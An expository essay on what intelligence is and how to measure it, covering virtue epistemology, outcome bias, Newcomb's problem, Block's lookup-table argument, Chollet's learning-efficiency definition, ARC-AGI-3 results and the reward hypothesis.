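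Sosa explains that a shot is skilful, wherever the arrow goes, if it left the bow at an angle, speed and direction that would have taken it to the bull's-eye in normal conditions. In these terms, the clever player's yes in round 13 is adroit but not accurate, and the dim player's no is the reverse. Sosa himself is interested in knowledge, which he takes to be apt belief, meaning belief that is true because the believer is competent, so a lucky guess isn't knowledge although it is true.

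Counting hits gives full credit to an arrow that reaches the target only because of the wind. Over many shots, though, the hit rate is a reasonable guide to skill, because an archer who needs two lucky gusts will usually miss, while a skilled one will usually hit in calm weather. To tell which hits were apt, meaning due to skill, an observer has to know how each arrow reached the target. This is often unnecessary, but it matters when there is only one attempt to judge, as with a general who has fought a single battle.

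Whether a success counts as luck or ability also depends on which conditions count as normal. If an archer had trained in a valley where the same two gusts always cross the range, allowing for them would be part of the skill. In *Epistemic Explanations*, Sosa later divides complete competence into skill, shape and situation. For example, a good driver may be in bad shape because he is asleep or drunk, or he may be awake and sober but on a bad road. This division helps to explain a failure, but someone still has to decide which roads a good driver should be able to handle. That is much the same problem as choosing the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula.

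### Choosing which shots to take

Competitors in an archery contest have to shoot when their turn comes, but a hunter can pick the target and the moment, or not shoot at all. So Sosa also asks whether a hunter's shot was well chosen. He calls a shot "meta-apt" if it takes an appropriate risk because the hunter is good at judging risks. Such a shot can still miss. A shot can also hit through skill, and so be apt, even though choosing to take it was a mistake. For example, a hunter who has been drinking may shoot in a storm, turn out to be just sober enough, and hit the target through skill during a lucky moment of calm. The best shots are "fully apt", meaning that they succeed through skill because the hunter judged the risk well.

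In *The Virtue Epistemologists* (Marshall, 2016), an interview, Sosa adds that the right amount of risk depends on the purpose of the hunt. A long shot may be sensible with a full quiver but foolish with the last arrow if better targets are likely to appear soon. He excludes consequences outside the hunt, so whether a shot feeds a starving family or is a murder doesn't affect how good it is as a shot. His standards therefore don't determine whether the goal was worth pursuing.

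One weakness of success rates is that anyone can raise theirs by avoiding difficult tasks. Sosa points out that an archer who only shot from a foot away would be very reliable but unimpressive. Suppose one hunter takes four easy shots in an afternoon and hits with all of them, while another takes twenty and hits with twelve. The first has the better rate, 100% against 60%, but the second brings home three times as much. The second may have wasted eight arrows on hopeless shots, or the first may have passed up good chances.

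Legg and Hutter's measure avoids part of this problem. Agents cannot choose their environments, and the score in each environment is the total reward, so missed chances and wasted arrows can both lower it. But the total doesn't show whether a hunter with a low score aims badly or chooses badly, which anyone training the hunter would need to know.

### Judging decisions by their results

People find it hard to ignore a result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by describing the same decision with different outcomes. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and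 in the other the man dies.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Baron and Hershey reminded them to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. The physician's decision in the heart case averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed. Across all matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. Each student saw both versions, and many said they had repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect smaller.

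Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still showed the bias, as did each of the four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

Medical cases may leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so another experiment used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated choices on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man chose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. His choice to gamble received an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The ratings also depended on the result of the option he turned down. His choice to take the $200 received an average rating of 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

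Another experiment was more relevant to ability because participants also predicted the physician's future competence, on a scale from 0 to 100. They were told that this physician only made the decision and that other staff carried out the procedure. Among participants who agreed that the outcome was irrelevant, the average prediction was higher after a good outcome in five of the six pairs of cases. Most of the differences were under 3 points, though one was nearly 12. This is weaker evidence than the ratings of the decisions.

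Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the physician's decision averaged 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps are larger than in the original experiment, perhaps because nobody could remember and repeat an earlier answer. Aiyer and colleagues did not include a version that left out the outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

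Only a minority of people in the replication (44) said that outcomes probably or definitely shouldn't count, and even they gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96). The others may have misunderstood what a decision is, or may have been following a rule that works well in ordinary life. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. For example, if a space shuttle explodes, it is reasonable to suspect bad decisions and hold an inquiry. They call relying on the result a bias only when the judge already has all the relevant information, as their participants did.

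Someone who tests an agent from outside, or pays a worker by results, rarely has that information. The experiments therefore suggest that people give a single result too much weight when they have better evidence, but they don't show that success is poor evidence of ability.

### When cleverer agents do worse

A more intelligent agent might fail for reasons other than luck. Suppose three cooks each roast a joint of meat in the same kitchen. One follows the recipe, and the roast is good. A cleverer cook knows that this make of oven runs cold, adds half an hour and burns the meat, because somebody has repaired the oven. A third, cleverer still, also notices the repairer's sticker and goes back to the time in the recipe. Each discovery reverses what the cook should do, so success falls and then recovers as intelligence rises.

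Unlike the archer's bad luck, the second cook's failure would recur every time in this kitchen until the cook learned from the burnt roast. Repeating the test there may therefore only confirm the wrong ranking. Testing the cooks in many kitchens would help, because most ovens of this make still run cold, and the second cook does better than the first with those.

But suppose nearly all of these ovens had been repaired. The first cook would then do better on average than the second, and so would be more intelligent by the success definition, at least in these kitchens. A defender of the definition can accept this. If noticing one more fact makes an agent do worse almost everywhere, it may be fair to say the agent thinks badly. A critic can reply that the second cook understands more about ovens, and that we should be able to ask whether understanding leads to success. If intelligence is defined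 as average success, then intelligence leads to success by definition, and there is nothing left to ask.

Cleverness can also be a disadvantage because of how other agents respond to it. People may accept deals with a trader who plainly can't work out how to cheat, but refuse the same deals with a cleverer one. In a world made up mostly of such deals, the simpler trader would count as more intelligent under the success view, unless the clever trader could convincingly act simple.

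### Newcomb's problem

Averaging removes the effect of gusts because the wind doesn't depend on who is shooting. An average is harder to interpret when the environment responds to the kind of agent in it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb.

A player sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. The player can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only the opaque box, or left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about each kind of player.

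The expected winnings are then:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

On these figures the player should take one box. Taking one box has the higher expected winnings whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box because it treats the player's choice as evidence about what is in the box.

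Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing the player does now can change that. Whatever the box contains, taking both gives the player $1,000 more. If the player thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of $501,000.

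The table shows what would happen on average if 1,000 players of each kind took part.

| Choice | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 990 players get $1,000,000 | 10 players get $0 | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | 10 players get $1,001,000 | 990 players get $1,000 | $11,000 |

People who take both boxes do better within each of the middle columns, but people who take one box do far better over all the players. The two sides can therefore disagree even if both have done the arithmetic correctly.

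In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers leave with about $1,000 almost every time, and anyone can foresee this, so their result isn't bad luck like a gust of wind that ruins a good shot. A supposedly rational method that reliably does so badly looks suspect.

The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, used the question as the title of a 1981 paper, in which he replied that the predictor rewards irrationality. When a rational player chose, the million was usually already out of reach, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. James Joyce, a later defender of causal decision theory, added that a two-boxer can envy one-boxers, and even wish to have been one, while still thinking it a mistake to leave the $1,000 behind.

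One-boxers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky answer that the predictor pays anybody it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so it doesn't reward irrationality as such. A player's prospects in Newcomb's problem depend only on what the player would do. A predictor that paid only people who choose by alphabetical order would be unfair, because two people who always did the same thing could get different amounts.

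Two-boxers have also tried to use the question "why ain'cha rich?" against evidential decision theorists. Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a variant of the game in 1978 in which the player opens the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the $1,000. Once the player has seen the contents, evidential decision theory also recommends taking the extra money. Yet if the predictor is good, nearly everyone who would leave it is a millionaire. An evidential decision theorist who relies on the question in the original game has to explain why it doesn't apply here.

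Frank Arntzenius gave a similar example in 2008. The Yankees win 90% of their baseball games against the Red Sox, and a gambler has to bet on every game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the gambler whether the bet will win. The Red Sox bet then looks $1 better whatever the news, because a winning bet brings in $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. So a gambler who treats the choice as evidence always bets on the Red Sox, and loses $70 over 100 typical games. Always betting on the Yankees, whatever the news, would win $70.

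Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied that gamblers who have heard the news should compare themselves only with others who have heard the same news. Among those, the people who bet on the Red Sox do better. Two-boxers similarly divide players into groups by whether the box is full, but a player in Newcomb's problem doesn't know which group to look at, while the gambler does.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who defend a third view called functional decision theory, compare whole policies instead. They think a player should leave the $1,000 even after seeing the million, because agents with that policy are the ones who find the million there. Causal decision theorists thus compare players whose boxes have the same contents, evidential decision theorists compare players with the same information, and functional decision theorists compare players with different policies, starting before the predictor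 fills the box.

Legg and Hutter's formula does not settle the dispute, because its environments respond only to the agent's past actions, not to its policy. An environment could fill the box at random beforehand, in which case taking both boxes is better. It could also fill the box after the player chooses, or fill it based on the player's choices in earlier rounds. Taking one box could then earn more, but a two-boxer would agree, since the choice would cause the money to be there. The average therefore leaves out the case that divides the two sides. That case may still arise in practice, since anyone with a copy of a computer program can run it in advance to see what it will do.

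So expected success can rank two agents only after someone has chosen the weights and what to hold fixed in the comparison. Once those choices are made, a large enough sample rules out luck as the reason one agent did better. But a one-boxer's lead of $979,000 would persist over any number of trials, and a two-boxer could still deny, without contradiction, that it shows greater intelligence.

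## Success that comes from knowledge, resources or brute force

A long run of successes rules out luck, but it doesn't show that the agent worked anything out. A cook could serve a good dinner every night for a year by following someone else's instructions, by outspending every rival, or by cooking forty versions of each dish and keeping the best. Whether such success counts as intelligence is easier to ask about an extreme case, such as a machine that converses well only because it has every answer stored in advance.

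### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. "Intelligence" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than having more of it than someone else.

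People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large and clever team listing all those in which one party always answers sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a remark, a machine searches this list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with the three lines so far and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

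The argument has three premises: the list is finite, so it could in principle exist; a machine with the list could respond sensibly to anything the judge might type; and a machine that only searches a list isn't intelligent. If all three are true, being able to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and how the machine produces its responses also matters. Block calls this conclusion psychologism.

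Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and most people agree at once. A critic could object that he has changed the meaning of "intelligence" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. Block replies with a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at the same time, as Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones is certain to get one point out of two, an excellent result for an amateur. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop treating the result as a sign of genius. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already takes into account that a performance may only copy someone else's.

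The machine is a problem for Legg and Hutter too, because their formula depends only on the rewards a policy earns. If a table and a person would always respond in the same way, they have the same policy and therefore the same score, however many environments they are tested in. Total reward in each environment is limited, so after enough cycles there is almost none left to earn. A finite table could copy an agent's choices up to that point and do nothing afterwards. If the number of possible observations is finite, a big enough table can therefore come as close as one likes to any agent's score, even AIXI's.

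### Whether the table could exist

Block guessed that there are about 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them. The table would then have to cover 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrived at a much larger number. He limited the judge to messages of 500 characters, made up mostly of the 10,000 most common words, and still counted about 10^367 possible messages per turn. With about 50 turns, the table needs well over 10^17,000 entries. The observable universe couldn't hold even the replies to the judge's first message, because its volume is only about 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, and a cubic Planck length is vastly smaller than an atom.

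The computer scientist Stuart Shieber asked how long a Turing test a memorizing machine could pass. His paper *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) accounts for both storage and communication time. A bigger store holds more conversations, but signals take longer to cross it. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as no more than a few seconds.

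Block had expected this objection and replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one conceivable case that fits the definition without being intelligent is enough to refute the definition. Dropping the time limit doesn't fix the definition either. Any given table eventually runs out of replies, but no person could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

Block's machine shows that intelligence is not the same as sensible conversation. But it hardly weakens sensible conversation as *evidence* of intelligence, because no lookup table in our universe could keep up such a conversation for a minute. Block suggested that a smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. McDermott answers that nobody has shown how to shrink the table much without solving the hard problems of understanding language, and a program that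 solved those problems would no longer be trivial.

### Whose intelligence it is

Block thinks that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it on the list. He doesn't think this is true of every intelligent machine that people build, because engineers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and it would then produce answers they had never thought of. In the same way, he says, children's intelligence is their own even if their parents' efforts made them intelligent.

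McDermott replies that a table doesn't need human authors. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. A mechanical procedure could in principle convert the program into a table that gives the same responses, and no person would have thought of the puns. McDermott regards this table as an "optimized" version of the program and argues that anyone who credits the program with a mind should credit the table with one too. The example refutes the claim that the intelligence must belong to the programmers. But if the procedure works out each reply by running the program, a defender of Block can say that the thinking took place then, and that the table is a recording of it.

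*Behaviorism and psychologism* attacks a different step, arguing that the machine's use of language, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. But a difference in its use of language would be hard to find, because the programmers can list any sensible reply. For example, Block lets them handle possible questions about today's news by imitating somebody who has been on a desert island for twenty-five years.

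One could also repair the definition by requiring an agent to respond sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, held that preventing this explosion is the task of intelligence. Block objects that the repair concedes his point, since it sets a condition on how the agent works inside. It might also exclude people, whose brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful. Still, the repair introduces the idea, developed in later definitions, of judging a success together with the resources it used.

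### Money and muscle

Wealth and strength also bring success. Over the last hundred years, a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, achieve most of their goals. That is a wide range of environments, far wider than the range in which it helps to know the birthdays of American presidents. Nobody thinks the money would make its owner more intelligent, but Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition doesn't exclude success that comes from wealth.

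Their formula does exclude it, because it treats an agent as only a policy. Wealth and physical strength are therefore part of the environment, where they affect what happens when the agent acts. A rich player and a poor player with the same policy get the same score. Likewise, a person who loses both legs can achieve less than before but is not necessarily less intelligent.

With real people, it is harder to say where the agent stops and the environment begins. Strength and charm belong to a person's body, but so does the brain, and quick thinking depends on the brain much as lifting depends on muscle. Counting neurons as the agent and muscles as the environment is therefore a choice, which McCarthy also makes when he refers to "the computational part". A tester also can't swap people's bodies or bank balances, so they have to equalise resources in another way, such as giving every cook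 the same kitchen and budget.

Treating resources as part of the environment doesn't correct for knowledge. Whatever an agent knows at the start is part of its policy, so a program that comes with all the answers still gets full credit for them.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposes a definition of intelligence that explicitly accounts for knowledge. He argues that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general intelligence because the person had to learn the game. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, whose programmers gave it the rules and a method of searching through moves.

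Training data can replace thinking in a similar way. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably. Chollet also describes a more practical version of Block's machine, a program that stores a vast number of game situations, each with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the action paired with it. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game.

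Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The value is how much the tester cares about the task. The skill is the level of performance that the system reaches. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might receive, and a course that doesn't lead to the required skill adds nothing.

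The other three quantities refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the fraction of this program that the system's starting state supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that training offers, added up step by step and expressed as a fraction of the program's length. Difficulty is the fraction of the program that neither the starting state nor the simplest perfect solution to the training examples supplies. For instance, the difficulty is zero if practice questions cover an exam completely.

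Suppose two learners take the same 100-step course and reach the same skill, one after 10 steps and the other after 100. Chollet counts only the first 10 steps as experience for the fast learner, who has nothing left to learn from the rest, but he counts all 100 for the slow one. The table adds a third learner that started with most of the solution. The numbers are made up.

| Learner | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty / (knowledge + experience) |
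|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Preprogrammed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because the same information counts again each time the learner fails to take it in. An examiner who saw only the final performances would rank all three learners equal. Legg and Hutter's formula would rank the preprogrammed learner first on this task, since it earns rewards while the others are still learning, but Chollet's formula ranks it last. Block's table scores even lower on Chollet's formula because it starts with the complete solution, which makes both the difficulty and its intelligence zero.

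Chollet's definition still counts success, because skill means scoring well on a task, but it divides that success by what went into achieving it. The definition has some of the same problems as universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate the fractions exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, and somebody has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts the choice of tasks as unavoidable, recommends tasks that matter to humans, and doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one.

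Whether knowledge should count against an agent is also debatable. Chollet's formula gives little credit to an experienced doctor who recognises a rare disease at once. That is reasonable if we want to know how well the doctor learns, but a patient wants a correct diagnosis and has no reason to care whether it comes from fast learning or thirty years of practice.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

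Chollet released a set of puzzles along with the definition, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has continued the series. In the first two versions, the solver had to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The foundation believes AI models eventually did well on these partly because they had trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. For example, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it what the code was.

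The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to discover what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and rely only on basic ideas that people seem to have from early in life, for example that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private so that developers can't train their models on them.

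The scoring is a rough version of Chollet's formula. The games are new, which should keep prior knowledge low and difficulty high, and the number of actions stands in for experience. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI finishes it in *a* actions, the score is (*h*/*a*)². With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The run ends if the AI takes more than five times the baseline number of actions. Later levels count for more because the player must combine what it learned in earlier ones.

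The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty. The score therefore penalises brute-force search only when the model carries it out through actions in the game.

ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player on each level as the baseline, and *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why it switched to the median. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest actions. The second-best player had probably guessed right, so the old baseline partly measured luck. ARC Prize also let a level score as much as 115%, so that one weak level would not spoil an otherwise excellent result. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

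The median covers only people who finished the level, so it is a stricter standard than the average person's performance. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each one. Players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. An AI that scores 100% has therefore done much better than a typical member of the public.

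When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI models scored almost nothing. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 0.5%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one test setup and 99.9% in another.

### One model with two scores

The two setups use different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game, and among other things it determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. In the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

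| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the harness makes a large difference at every setting. The amount of reasoning has a large effect in the standard harness but very little with the Provider Adapter. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

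Some harnesses contain human ideas about how to play, so the score may reflect the intelligence of whoever wrote the harness. In early tests on a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built while working on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. This illustrates Block's point about the programmers, since the researchers' good strategy helped the model only where it fit the game. The foundation took these results as a reason to ban special harnesses from its official leaderboard.

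That explanation doesn't seem to apply to Astra. The Provider Adapter uses general features for managing long conversations, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it contains advice about the games. It adds memory, which the human testers had throughout. A person who forgot everything between moves except for a few written notes would also play worse, and we would blame the forgetting rather than the person's reasoning.

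The agent being tested is the model together with its harness, so Astra's two scores belong to two different agents, and neither is the model's true score. ARC Prize now reports both, using the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it.

The high score is better evidence of what the model can do than the low one. A model that wins nearly every private game in few actions must be able to play them well, unless it somehow knew the games already. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the setup kept the model from using it. The scores below 1% in March are therefore weaker evidence about those models' limits than they seemed at the time.

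Astra scored 99.9% and needed less experience of each new game than people did, but the test doesn't measure how much knowledge it brought from training, or how much people bring from years of life. Winning also doesn't prove understanding, since replays show a model winning some levels with a wrong theory of the game. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they solved it. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike much of the real world.

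### Test scores and success in life

Researchers can give people an intelligence test and see decades later who has succeeded. Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (2007) combined dozens of such studies, with tens of thousands of participants in all. Test scores correlated at 0.56 with education, a little over 0.4 with occupational status, and about 0.2 with income. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a straight-line prediction from test scores accounts for, which is about 31% for education and 4% for income. People's school grades and their parents' social status predicted success nearly as well as the tests did.

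Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability among Top Earners* (2023), compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a cognitive test taken for military service. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income.

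These results make income a poor measure of a person's intelligence, especially among the rich. They are weaker evidence against the success view itself, because the researchers chose income and status to measure success, and many intelligent people want other things. A salary also reflects only one life, with one family and one labour market, while Legg and Hutter average over many environments. But anyone judging intelligence by success outside the laboratory has to work with single lives like these.

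### Definitions without goals

Since knowledge, resources and brute force can also produce success, one might try to define intelligence without mentioning goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict, which a tester can compare in humans and machines without considering their goals. But the paper finds that prediction alone can't explain how an agent's predictions lead to its behaviour or benefit the agent, so it adds a second component, the ability to benefit from predictions, which it calls "gainability".

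The second component prevents a system that foresees everything but never acts from counting as perfectly intelligent. However, it means the definition again needs a standard of success, because whether something is a benefit depends on what somebody wants or needs. It may also make the measure depend on wealth again. If two people both foresee that a share price will rise, but only one has the money to buy shares, only that person can profit from the prediction. Removing the effect of money would again require separating the agent from its resources.

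*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* measures capacity instead. Its "intelligence density" is

log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of the system's complete description in bits. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. The measure favours systems that can do many different things without storing each one separately.

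Block's table has an extremely low density, as it should. For conversations of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table needs 10^400 entries and about 10^403 bits. Dividing the base-2 logarithm of 10^400, which is only about 1,300, by the number of bits gives a density of about 10^(−400). By contrast, a short program for multiplying numbers stays the same length however long the numbers get, while the number of its possible answers keeps growing, so its density grows without limit. In the paper's terms, such a system *knows* its domain, whereas a table has only memorised it.

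This gives a clear reason for rejecting the table, but the density depends on the level of description as well as the choice of domain. The same brain gets one value if its parts are synapses and another if they are molecules. The absolute values can also look strange. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, while a multiplication table for single digits has about 0.01. According to the paper, what matters is how the density changes as the domain grows, and the domain is fixed in both of these examples.

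A computer's circuit for adding numbers of a certain length adds every pair of them correctly, but a circuit for numbers twice as long needs about twice as many parts. The density of such circuits therefore never grows much, and according to the paper, they compute addition without knowing it. A short program that gives the same answers for all those numbers does know addition, but only because it would also work for longer numbers, which the circuit will never receive.

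## Reward and punishment as the measure of success

Definitions that leave out goals still need someone to choose a domain or decide what counts as a benefit. Legg and Hutter keep goals but represent them through reward, and they compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense, a dog's goal is always to get the biscuit. But the trainer decides which trick earns the biscuit, so in a broader sense any trick the trainer can think of can become the dog's goal.

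Using reward this way assumes that reward can express any goal we might want to test. It also leaves open what a score below zero would mean and whose goals the rewards should represent.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from rewards. In a collection of short essays that includes *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, Richard Sutton (2001), one of the field's founders, lists fourteen principles of intelligence. The first, which researchers call the reward hypothesis, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Sutton admits that he worded the principles in absolute terms, and thinks some would still be interesting without the word "all".

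*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines the reward hypothesis with McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If every goal comes down to reward, anyone who fully solved the problem of learning from reward would have built an intelligent machine. In a panel discussion published by AIhub, another speaker asked Sutton whether an agent that tries to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent. Sutton said this was "not unfair".

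Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history lists everything the agent observed and did. Suppose a host can compare any two evenings from start to finish. The host can also compare gambles, such as an even chance of a superb evening or a dull one against the certainty of a decent one. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

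1. The host can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
2. If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. If A is better than B, it stays better when the host mixes each of them with the same chance of some third outcome.
4. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Putting the same experience *t* before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(*t*) from 0 to 1, which depends only on *t*.

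The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone who meets them ranks gambles as if each history had a numerical value, called its utility, and the best gamble were the one with the highest expected utility. These four are enough to define a reward, since the agent can receive, after each step, the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

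The fifth condition makes this unnecessary. If *u* is the utility and *h* is whatever follows *t*, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The reward *r*(*t*) depends only on the latest experience, which makes it a Markov reward. Suppose a good soup has a reward of 3 and a γ of 0.5, and the main course is worth 10 if it is beef and 4 if it is fish. Soup then beef is worth 3 + 5 = 8, and soup then fish is worth 3 + 2 = 5. The soup halves the difference between the main courses but doesn't change which one is better.

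Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a Markov reward and discount of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions. The proof also has a computer-checkable version. So the hypothesis is true of only some goals, and the dispute is then over whether a ranking that breaks one of the conditions is still a goal.

### Goals that simple rewards cannot express

Suppose the host serves a starter and a main course, each either beef or fish, and only wants them to be different. A Markov reward for the main course can't depend on the starter, so whichever dish earns more after a beef starter also earns more after a fish starter. The host therefore can't use such a reward to encourage variety.

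Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study such cases by imagining a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and writes a reward function so that an agent, Bob, will learn it. In one example, Bob moves around a grid and Alice wants him always to go in the same direction, but doesn't care which. If the reward depends only on Bob's position and move, no reward function will make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

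*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward can make always going left and always going up the only two best policies for Bob. If both are the best he can do wherever he starts, then left and up are both best moves in every square, so he does equally well by going left, then up, then left again. Similarly, no Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

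These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies. For nearly every type of environment and task they tried, some tasks had no suitable Markov reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found a fast method that determines whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, produces one.

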